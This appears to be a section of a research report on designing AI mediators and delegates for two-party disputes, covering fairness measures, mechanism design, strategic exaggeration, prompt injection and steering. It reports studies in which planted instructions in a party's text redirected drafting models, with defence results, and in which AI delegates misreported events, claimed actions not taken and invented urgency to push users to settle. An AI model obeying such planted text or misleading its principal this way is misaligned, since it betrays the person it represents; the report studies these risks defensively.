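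Some of the failures depend on group size. Two delegates who take turns are unlikely to leave all the work to each other the way the sixteen computing delegates did. But an unread message can cause trouble even between two. If the seller's delegate corrects the return deadline while the buyer's delegate is accepting the earlier terms, the two sides will think they agreed to different deals. To prevent this, the software should refuse an acceptance until the accepting delegate has read everything the other side has sent, and each acceptance should apply to one numbered version of the terms.

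### How evenly the users did

A high total can leave some users with nothing, so Paliskara and colleagues also measured evenness in the ten computing scenarios with four users. They used the Jain index, where x_1 to x_n are the users' results:

J = (x_1 + … + x_n)² / (n × (x_1² + … + x_n²))

With four users, the index is 1 if everyone does equally well and 0.25 if only one person gets anything. Opus 5 spread results more evenly than Sonnet 5 and the GPT models. The index leaves out runs in which all four users got nothing, so it can make an unsuccessful team look better than it was.

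An even result isn't always fair. In the scenario with Nadia and Rosa, one plan would run all of Nadia's jobs and the five most useful of a colleague's ten, using 99 of the 100 million tokens. If we measure each user's result as the share of their jobs' total value that the plan completes, Nadia gets 100%, the colleague gets 81.5% and the other two get nothing. The index is only about 0.49, even though one of the two who get nothing said that Friday was fine.

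With two parties, the index runs from 0.5 to 1. The jersey package worth 100 points to the buyer and 15.1 to the seller scores 0.65, while the package with the largest Nash product, worth 70 and 61.1 points, scores almost 1. An operator could use the index to find lopsided settlements, but the index depends on how each party's points are scaled and leaves out what either would get without a deal.

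### Who should know the parties' priorities

*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a dispute, because each agent tried to gain as much as possible for itself. In one game, two agents traded goods they valued differently. The researchers varied what each knew about the other: nothing, its ranking of the goods, or its exact values. They also tested a mediator that looked for the trade with the largest combined gain, which both agents then had to accept.

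The mediator's results were nearly optimal when it had exact values. On the same markets, agents that negotiated directly did better with only the order of preferences than with exact values. An operator can therefore give a mediator exact values without assuming that delegates should have them too.

An agent with exact values can see how much more it could demand. In direct trades between copies of GPT-6 Sol, the combined gain fell from 97.7% of the maximum to 90.8% when the agents had exact values instead of rankings. In one set of markets, agents with exact values also made more than twice as many counteroffers that raised their own gain but lowered the total. But the effect varied between models, and Claude Sonnet 5's combined gain rose from 72.1% to 85.6%. These trades involved two kinds of goods. When there were ten kinds, exact values improved the results of nine of the ten models,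 presumably because good trades were harder to find.

Another game involved a single price, so the agents could only divide a fixed gain. Erdogan and colleagues scored the balance of each deal with a version of the Nash product:

balance = 4 × buyer's gain × seller's gain / (total gain)²

An even split scores 1. If the used-car seller would accept as little as $11,500 and the buyer would pay up to $12,500, a price of $12,000 scores 1 and a price of $12,400 scores 0.36.

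When two copies of Grok 4.7 knew only whether a deal was possible, they agreed in 80% of negotiations of up to six messages, and the deals had an average balance of 0.89. When they knew each other's exact limits, they always agreed, but the average balance fell to 0.17. A single deal with a balance of 0.17 would give one side about 96% of the gain. Sellers got 98.7% of the gain when they made the first offer and 17.4% when the buyer did. Under the same conditions, Claude Opus 5.5's deals had an average balance of 0.92.

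Revealing the limits produced more settlements, but in a dispute over price, telling both delegates only whether their limits overlap is safer unless tests show that the chosen models divide the gain fairly when they know the limits.

Too much secrecy also causes problems. *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on a scheduling task in which five agents could each see only their own user's calendar. The agents had to arrange three-person meetings while moving as few existing commitments as possible, and some commitments were more disruptive to move than others. The models scheduled 77% to 93% of the meetings, and sending more messages did not reliably reduce the disruption.

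For comparison, the researchers ran simple procedures without language models. In one, each participant told the organiser how inconvenient every time slot was, and the organiser chose the least inconvenient. This procedure, which works much like a coordinator, scheduled every meeting with little inconvenience. A procedure set to protect privacy revealed nothing measurable about the calendars but scheduled fewer than half of the meetings.

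Sharing some information helps the group more than it harms privacy. When some commitments were more burdensome than others, GPT-5.4 Mini revealed relatively little about its users' calendars, but the extra burden fell very unevenly among them. It offered time slots about as often as other models, but mentioned its user's burdens or constraints much less often (6.3% against 29.2%). Llama 4 Maverick revealed even less overall, yet its users shared the burden most evenly, so Zou and colleagues conclude that the kind of information an agent withholds matters more than the amount.

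The buyer's delegate can likewise keep the buyer's limit secret while saying that the refund matters more than the apology. Without some such information, the seller's delegate can't propose a useful trade. But CalBench assumes that agents report honestly, and a disputant may gain from misreporting.

### Ten ways to draft one statement

Drafting a shared text also involves choosing between one agent and several. Habermolt's delegates write candidate statements and rank them, and its developers feared that a delegate might write to win rather than to represent its user. Low and colleagues compared this method with nine others on ten of the site's discussions. The table shows five of the ten.

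Two AI judges assessed each statement. To assess representativeness, a judge read each participant's profile and opinion, then chose between the statement and one that a single model had written in the ordinary way. A choice counted only if it stayed the same when the order of the two statements was reversed. The judges also rated from 1 to 5 how readily someone could act on the statement.

| Method | Representative: GPT-5.4 Mini's view | Representative: Claude Haiku 4.5's view | Actionable: GPT-5.4 Mini | Actionable: Claude Haiku 4.5 |
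|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model writes | 50% | 50% | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| One model writes and must be specific | 26% | 87% | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Delegates write and rank | 62% | 93% | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| One model writes 15 candidates, delegates rank them | 24% | 36% | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Delegates write from their own user's view, and a judge picks the most acceptable | 23% | 42% | 1.9 | 1.3 |

The first row is 50% by definition. Both judges found the statements that delegates wrote and ranked to be the most representative, and they found the single model's specific statements to be the most actionable. The developers' fear therefore seems unfounded, at least for these discussions.

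The result for actionability is the more convincing of the two, because the judges disagreed sharply about whether the specific statements represented the participants. One judge preferred those statements in 26% of comparisons and the other in 87%. The delegates also had weeks to develop their statements, while the other methods had less time, and nobody asked the users which statement they preferred.

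A settlement has to be specific enough to act on, like "The seller will refund $75 within five days of receiving the jersey". Low and colleagues suggest that a designer could have a model rewrite the most representative statement to make it more specific. In a dispute, the rewrite may add terms that nobody has agreed to, such as the five-day deadline, so the software should mark every addition and ask both parties to approve it.

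## Exaggeration, planted instructions and hidden steering

Every design needs information about what the parties want, and each party can gain by misstating it. Suppose a program picks the deal with the highest Nash product in the jersey dispute, using the points each side reports and counting a failure to agree as zero for both. If both report honestly, the buyer gets a full refund, the buyer's review comes down and the seller's stays up.

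### Lying about priorities

Suppose the seller exaggerates, reporting 60 points for avoiding a refund, 30 for removing the buyer's review, 5 for keeping their own review and 5 for an apology. The honest deal then has a Nash product of 70 × 40 = 2,800. The product for a partial refund with both reviews removed is 57.5 × 65 = 3,737.5, so the program picks that deal instead.

Measured by the parties' true points, the seller's score rises by 3.75, from 61.1 to 64.85, and the buyer's falls by 12.5, from 70 to 57.5, so the total drops by 8.75. The table compares this lie with some others. Reported points are listed in this order: the refund, removal of the other side's review, keeping one's own review, and an apology. Both sides apologise in every deal.

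| Who lies | Points reported | Deal the program picks | Seller's true score | Buyer's true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | Full refund, buyer's review removed | 61.1 | 70 |
| Seller | 60, 30, 5, 5 | Partial refund, both reviews removed | 64.85 | 57.5 |
| Seller | 70, 10, 10, 10 | No refund, seller's review removed | 54 | 43 |
| Seller | 60, 19, 20, 1 | Partial refund, buyer's review removed | 80.55 | 41.5 |
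| Buyer | 60, 26, 2, 12 | Full refund, both reviews removed | 45.4 | 86 |

A cruder lie can backfire. A seller who reports 70, 10, 10 and 10 pays no refund, but the buyer's bad review stays up and the seller's own review comes down. The seller ends with 54 points, fewer than an honest report would have earned, because the program gives the buyer's review little weight.

The seller's most profitable lie in the table (60, 19, 20 and 1) depends on knowing the buyer's points. If the buyer gave 16 points instead of 14 to keeping their own review, and 14 instead of 16 to removing the seller's, the same lie would produce a partial refund with both reviews left up, and the seller would score only 50.25. The operator should therefore hide each side's points from the other until both have reported.

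Lying about the no-deal outcome takes less knowledge. A seller who claims that walking away is worth 54.6 points, when it is really worth nothing, also gets the deal worth 80.55. The operator can check some of these claims, for example by asking for the marketplace's refund policy or the card company's rules. Overclaiming can also lose the seller the deal. If walking away really is worth 54.6 points to the seller and 14 to the buyer, an honest seller gets 80.55, but a seller who claims it is worth 85 gets no deal, because no package gives the seller more than 85 and the buyer more than 14.

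Even the averages used here may include some strategic reporting. Hale and Gratch paid participants a bonus based on the points each participant had assigned to the issues, so that participants would pursue what they said they wanted. But a participant who cared only about the bonus could have put more points on something easy to win, such as an apology.

### What a trusted mediator can do

Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s in mechanism design, the theory of how to make rules for people who have private information. Myerson (2007) explains it with a small example in his Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*.

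A seller owns an object worth either $0 or $80 to them and either $20 or $100 to a buyer. Each knows only their own value and thinks the other's two values are equally likely. A mediator asks both for their values, recommends a sale whenever the buyer's reported value is higher, and sets the price halfway between the two reported values.

This seems fair, but it rewards lying. Take a seller who values the object at $0 and faces an honest buyer:

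- An honest report brings a price of $10 or $50, each half the time, for an average profit of $30.
- A claim of $80 loses the sale to the $20 buyer but brings $90 from the $100 buyer, for an average profit of $45.

The revelation principle, which several economists discovered independently, is that a trusted mediator can produce the same results as any procedure, including direct haggling, in which each party follows the strategy that is best for them given what the other does. The mediator hears each party in confidence and follows a known rule that makes honesty each party's best policy.

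The proof uses a mediator that asks each party for the truth, works out what they would have said and done in the original procedure, including any lies, and applies the result. If a party could gain by lying to this mediator, they could also have gained by changing their strategy in the original procedure, which contradicts the assumption that their strategy was already the best.

In one stable outcome of the halfway rule in Myerson's example, the seller always claims $80 and the buyer tells the truth. A mediator can reproduce this outcome by ignoring the seller's report and setting a price of $90 whenever the buyer reports $100. Both parties can now be honest, but the price favours the seller just as much as before.

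The principle applies to delegates too, since bargaining between two delegates is also a procedure. In theory, they can't achieve anything that a trusted mediator couldn't. In practice, the parties may not trust an AI mediator with their secrets or believe that it will follow its rule. The theory also assumes that people calculate their interests well, which an angry buyer may not do.

### Why some good deals fail

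Myerson also works out the best mediation rule for his example, among rules that treat both sides alike and give neither side a reason to lie. If the seller's value is $0 and the buyer's is $100, the object sells for $50. If only one of them is eager to trade, the mediator recommends a sale with probability 5/6, at the reluctant party's value ($20 or $80), so the eager party gets the whole $20 gain.

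An eager seller now expects $33.33 whether they lie or tell the truth, so they have no reason to lie. But the rule also prevents one in nine worthwhile sales. The mediator has to follow the rule even when it can see that a blocked sale would be worthwhile. An AI trained to be helpful might propose the sale anyway, and once sellers expected that, lying would be profitable again.

The incentive to be honest also depends on each side reporting without knowing what the other has said. A seller who learns before reporting that the buyer is eager earns an average of $66.67 by lying, compared with $50 by being honest. In a shared conversation, whoever states their priorities second has this advantage.

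The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem (1983) generalises the problem. Suppose a buyer and a seller each have a private value for an object, and the possible values overlap, so that neither can be sure a sale is worthwhile. Then no procedure can meet all of these conditions:

- Taking part is voluntary, so nobody expects to lose by it.
- The procedure pays for itself, with no money from outside.
- A sale happens whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

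The Nobel Prize's *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* illustrates the theorem with a piano. Suppose its value to the owner and its value to the buyer are each equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000. Both submit a sealed price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade halfway between. The best outcome this can produce has each side shading its price as follows:

owner's price = 2/3 × owner's value + $250

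buyer's price = 2/3 × buyer's value + $83.33

An owner who values the piano at $400 asks for about $517, and a buyer who values it at $600 offers about $483. They don't trade, although a sale would have created $200 of value. When both sides exaggerate this way, a sale happens only if the buyer's value exceeds the owner's by at least $250.

No other procedure produces a larger expected gain in this example. This one misses about 44% of the worthwhile sales, but those are the sales that would benefit the parties least, so the parties still capture about 84% of the possible value.

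Outside money could solve the problem in principle. If the buyer paid the owner's reported value and the owner received the buyer's, neither could gain by lying alone. But someone would have to cover the $200 difference in the example above, and the two could collude, with the owner reporting $0 and the buyer $1,000. The problem also disappears if the ranges of possible owner and buyer values don't overlap. For example, if every owner would accept $500 and every buyer would pay it, a fixed price of $500 always works.

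The theorem covers a single sale and the jersey dispute has several issues, but the false reports above show that the disputants also have an incentive to misreport. Neither a mediator nor a pair of delegates can remove that incentive and still guarantee that the parties reach every worthwhile deal.

Delegates may also misreport on their own. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), AI agents submitted rankings to procedures that matched them with partners. Under the Boston mechanism, some agents misreported often and usually did at least as well as they would have by being truthful. Under another procedure, EADA, lies often left them worse off, even when a better lie would have helped them. The agents knew everyone's full preferences, but a delegate in a dispute would not.

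### Instructions hidden in a party's text

A party can also try to influence the AI directly through prompt injection, which is text that the AI treats as an instruction instead of as content. In a dispute, this text might appear in a party's account, a message or an attached document.

Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, tested how well planted instructions work on models that draft group statements. He took opinions on yes-or-no policy questions from the Habermas Machine experiments, replaced one person's opinion with an instruction, and checked whether the draft's position changed. All seven models were small or inexpensive.

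Every model was vulnerable to planted text, especially when opinions were evenly split. Instructions to support a policy turned 79.2% of ambiguous drafts and 58% of opposing drafts into agreement. Text that read like a command worked better than emotional appeals or invented statistics, which suggests that the models were confusing content with instructions rather than being persuaded. Two disputants are always evenly split, so disputes between two people may be among the riskier cases.

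He then added defences one at a time to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta.

| Defences | Drafts whose position was wrong after an attack |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| A detector that deletes suspicious text | 47.7% |
| The same, plus a structured summary of each opinion | 41.6% |
| The same, plus training to count the positions before drafting | 20.2% |

The detector caught more than 99% of the planted texts and flagged no genuine opinions, yet almost half the drafts were still wrong. So much of the remaining error probably came from the model's poor counting rather than the attack. Giving a model a calculator to count positions, instead of training it, reduced the share of wrong drafts to 29.6%.

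The full set of defences changed the position of about 15% of drafts even when nobody had attacked. Gudiño-Rosero also warns that attackers can study any published detector and write text to get past it. The test used fairly simple attacks and did not include the strongest current models, so the rates for a real system could be higher or lower.

Counting positions doesn't help with two people, because there is no majority. The nearest equivalent is to let an ordinary program choose the package from the parties' numbers. Planted text can't affect that calculation, but it can still affect how the AI words the agreement.

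### How exposure differs by design

| Design | What planted text could do | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Shared conversation | Tilt the AI's summaries and proposals | The other party, unless the text is hidden in a file |
| Private sessions | Tilt proposals, or draw out what the other party confided | Only someone who can read the sessions |
| Individual input collection | Change the draft's wording, and its terms if the AI chooses them | The other party, if they see the account before the AI drafts |
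| A delegate each | Make the opposing delegate reveal its limit or accept a bad offer | That delegate's person, from the record of the negotiation |

A delegate has the clearest rule to follow, because only its own person may instruct it and it can treat anything the other side writes as content, not as instructions. In a shared conversation, both parties may legitimately ask for things, so the AI has to distinguish an ordinary request, such as "Please draft this with a full refund," from an attempt to take over the process. This makes planted instructions harder to define as well as harder to stop.

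But a delegate's mistake can seriously harm the person it represents, because nobody else in the negotiation is protecting that person's interests. Software that blocks any deal outside the mandate limits the damage, but it can't stop the delegate from revealing a secret. The most sensitive figures are therefore safer in that software than in the text the delegate reads.

In private sessions, separate instances that exchange only numbers and fixed options protect against planted text for the same reason that they protect against leaks. Documents can contain hidden text, so in any design the operator should convert attachments to plain text and let the parties check exactly what the AI will read. If a file is confidential, a neutral reviewer can check it instead.

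### Steering by a shared mediator

The AI can also influence the result on its own. A shared mediator has a good deal of power over how both sides understand the dispute, because it can decide which issues come first, what counts as a normal refund and which settlement packages to suggest.

Suppose the mediator offers the buyer and the seller a choice between two packages. Both include a partial refund, apologies from each side and the removal of the buyer's review. One also removes the seller's review. The packages are worth 57.5 and 41.5 points to the buyer, who may feel that the mediator has listened, but the mediator never offered the full refund, worth 70 points. Every message is true and both parties can read it, so they could notice the steering only by thinking of the options the mediator left out.

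One safeguard is to have each party write down two or three packages before the mediator suggests any. Another is to let each party browse all 48 packages, sorted by that party's own points.

*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) proposes a stricter limit, arguing that AI should never reach conclusions on the participants' behalf. It distinguishes AI that finds agreement among positions people have written from AI that writes the agreement itself. The limit would greatly reduce a mediator's power to frame the outcome. But Hale and Gratch's AI suggested trade-offs much more often than human novices did, and a mediator confined to the parties' own proposals couldn't suggest store credit if neither had thought of it. For a dispute, it seems better to allow suggestions and label them as the AI's.

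Researchers can look for steering by comparing people who used the AI with people who didn't. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), 30.1% of participants changed their rating of a policy after reflecting with an AI, compared with 23.0% in a static version of the exercise and 17.4% in a control group. But average opinion moved similarly in all three groups over the whole experiment, and the paper concludes that the AI did not systematically steer people.

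An average can miss steering that pushes different people in opposite directions. For example, if an AI nudged buyers towards accepting less and sellers towards offering more, the average position might not change, so the operator should check each role separately.

### Steering by a delegate

A delegate has less influence over the other side but more over its own person, who may know about the negotiation only from its reports. When Pan and colleagues simulated negotiations with a fully involved user, delegates misreported events in 13.0% of cases, claimed to have done something they hadn't in 3.3%, and invented urgency in 2.5%.

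One delegate pushed its user to accept a deal by claiming that the seller wouldn't lower the price, although the seller had never said so. Another said it would finalise a deal unless the user objected within two minutes, although there was no time limit. Nothing in the experiment suggests that these misleading statements were planned, but they would affect a buyer deciding whether to settle much as deliberate lies would.

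This steering is harder to notice than a mediator's. The opponent never sees what the delegate tells its person, and has no reason to object if that person concedes something as a result. The person can't check the delegate's report without reading the negotiation. The reliable way to find misreporting is to compare the private conversation with the negotiation. The operator's software can do this by attaching the other side's exact words to every report. For advice such as "this is a good offer", the person could give the full record to a model from another company and ask for a second opinion.

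### Steering by the provider

The company that supplies the model can influence every dispute the model handles, whatever the design. It might do so deliberately, for example if a marketplace wanted to pay fewer refunds, or accidentally, by changing how the model is trained.

Separate delegates offer little protection against hidden steering if both come from the same provider. In Chen and colleagues' model, if each delegate gives equal weight to its person's wishes and to an assumed normal refund of 60%, a buyer who wants everything back and a seller who wants to pay nothing end up with a refund of 55%. If the provider changes the assumption to 40%, the refund falls to 45%. Neither delegate has favoured the other side, and the buyer and seller would see nothing unusual.

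A detailed mandate reduces this influence. If each delegate gives 90% of the weight to its person's wishes, the same change moves the result by only two percentage points. In the model, people whose wishes are already close to the AI's assumption have the least reason to explain them, so a later change in the assumption would affect them most.

A single pair of disputants could not detect a small bias. Suppose a new version of the model lowers the share of buyers who get a full refund from 50% to 45%. An auditor would need about 1,560 disputes from before the change and another 1,560 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Only the provider, the operator or someone with access to their records has that many cases.

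If the lean was there from the start, there is no earlier version without it to compare against. The auditor then has to run the same disputes through other companies' models, or check the results against the rule the system was supposed to follow.

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman et al., 2025) compares an organisation that runs public deliberations to a vendor of election systems. It says that such a process needs, among other qualities, to resist adversarial behaviour and to keep records that outsiders can understand. The comparison also suits dispute resolution, where an operator could publish its instructions, its rule for choosing packages and the model version, and let an outside auditor rerun a sample of cases with the parties' consent.

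### An exaggeration test

Before using a system, the operator can measure how much a party would gain by lying to it.

1. Collect pairs of disputants whose true points are known, or invent them. Include a wide range of priorities and no-deal outcomes.
2. Run each dispute with honest reports and record both sides' scores.
3. Change one party's report and nothing else. Try moving 10, 20 and 30 points to that party's top issue, exchanging its top two priorities, and overstating what it would get without a deal.
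4. Run the dispute again and score the result with the true points.
5. Record the liar's gain or loss, the other party's gain or loss, and whether there was still a deal.
6. Repeat the test with the other party lying, then with both.

If a program chooses the package, the operator can test all 1,771 ways to divide 100 points among four issues in steps of five, which takes a computer only moments. Hale and colleagues' corpus of jersey disputes contains real people's point allocations and would supply realistic opponents. Its licence allows only non-commercial use, so a marketplace would have to collect its own data.

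An AI mediator that infers priorities from conversation needs to be tested with exaggeration expressed in words. For example, a simulated seller can insist that the refund matters most while giving reasons that suggest the seller cares more about the review. Because the AI's proposals vary by chance, the test should be run several times with the exaggeration and several times without it.

*Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) reports a similar test that swapped each party's top two declared priorities while the dialogue still reflected the true order. A system that used only the declarations consistently recommended the wrong split. One that also read the dialogue did only slightly better, so an operator shouldn't count on an AI to detect a false report.

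The average gain from exaggerating matters more than the largest one, because a liar rarely knows the other side's points. If exaggerating helps the liar on average, the operator can try another rule for choosing packages and compare the two rules on how much a liar gains and how good the deals are when the parties are honest. The operator can also show the parties an example of a lie that leaves the liar worse off, such as the seller who reports 70, 10, 10 and 10, but shouldn't tell them that lying never helps.
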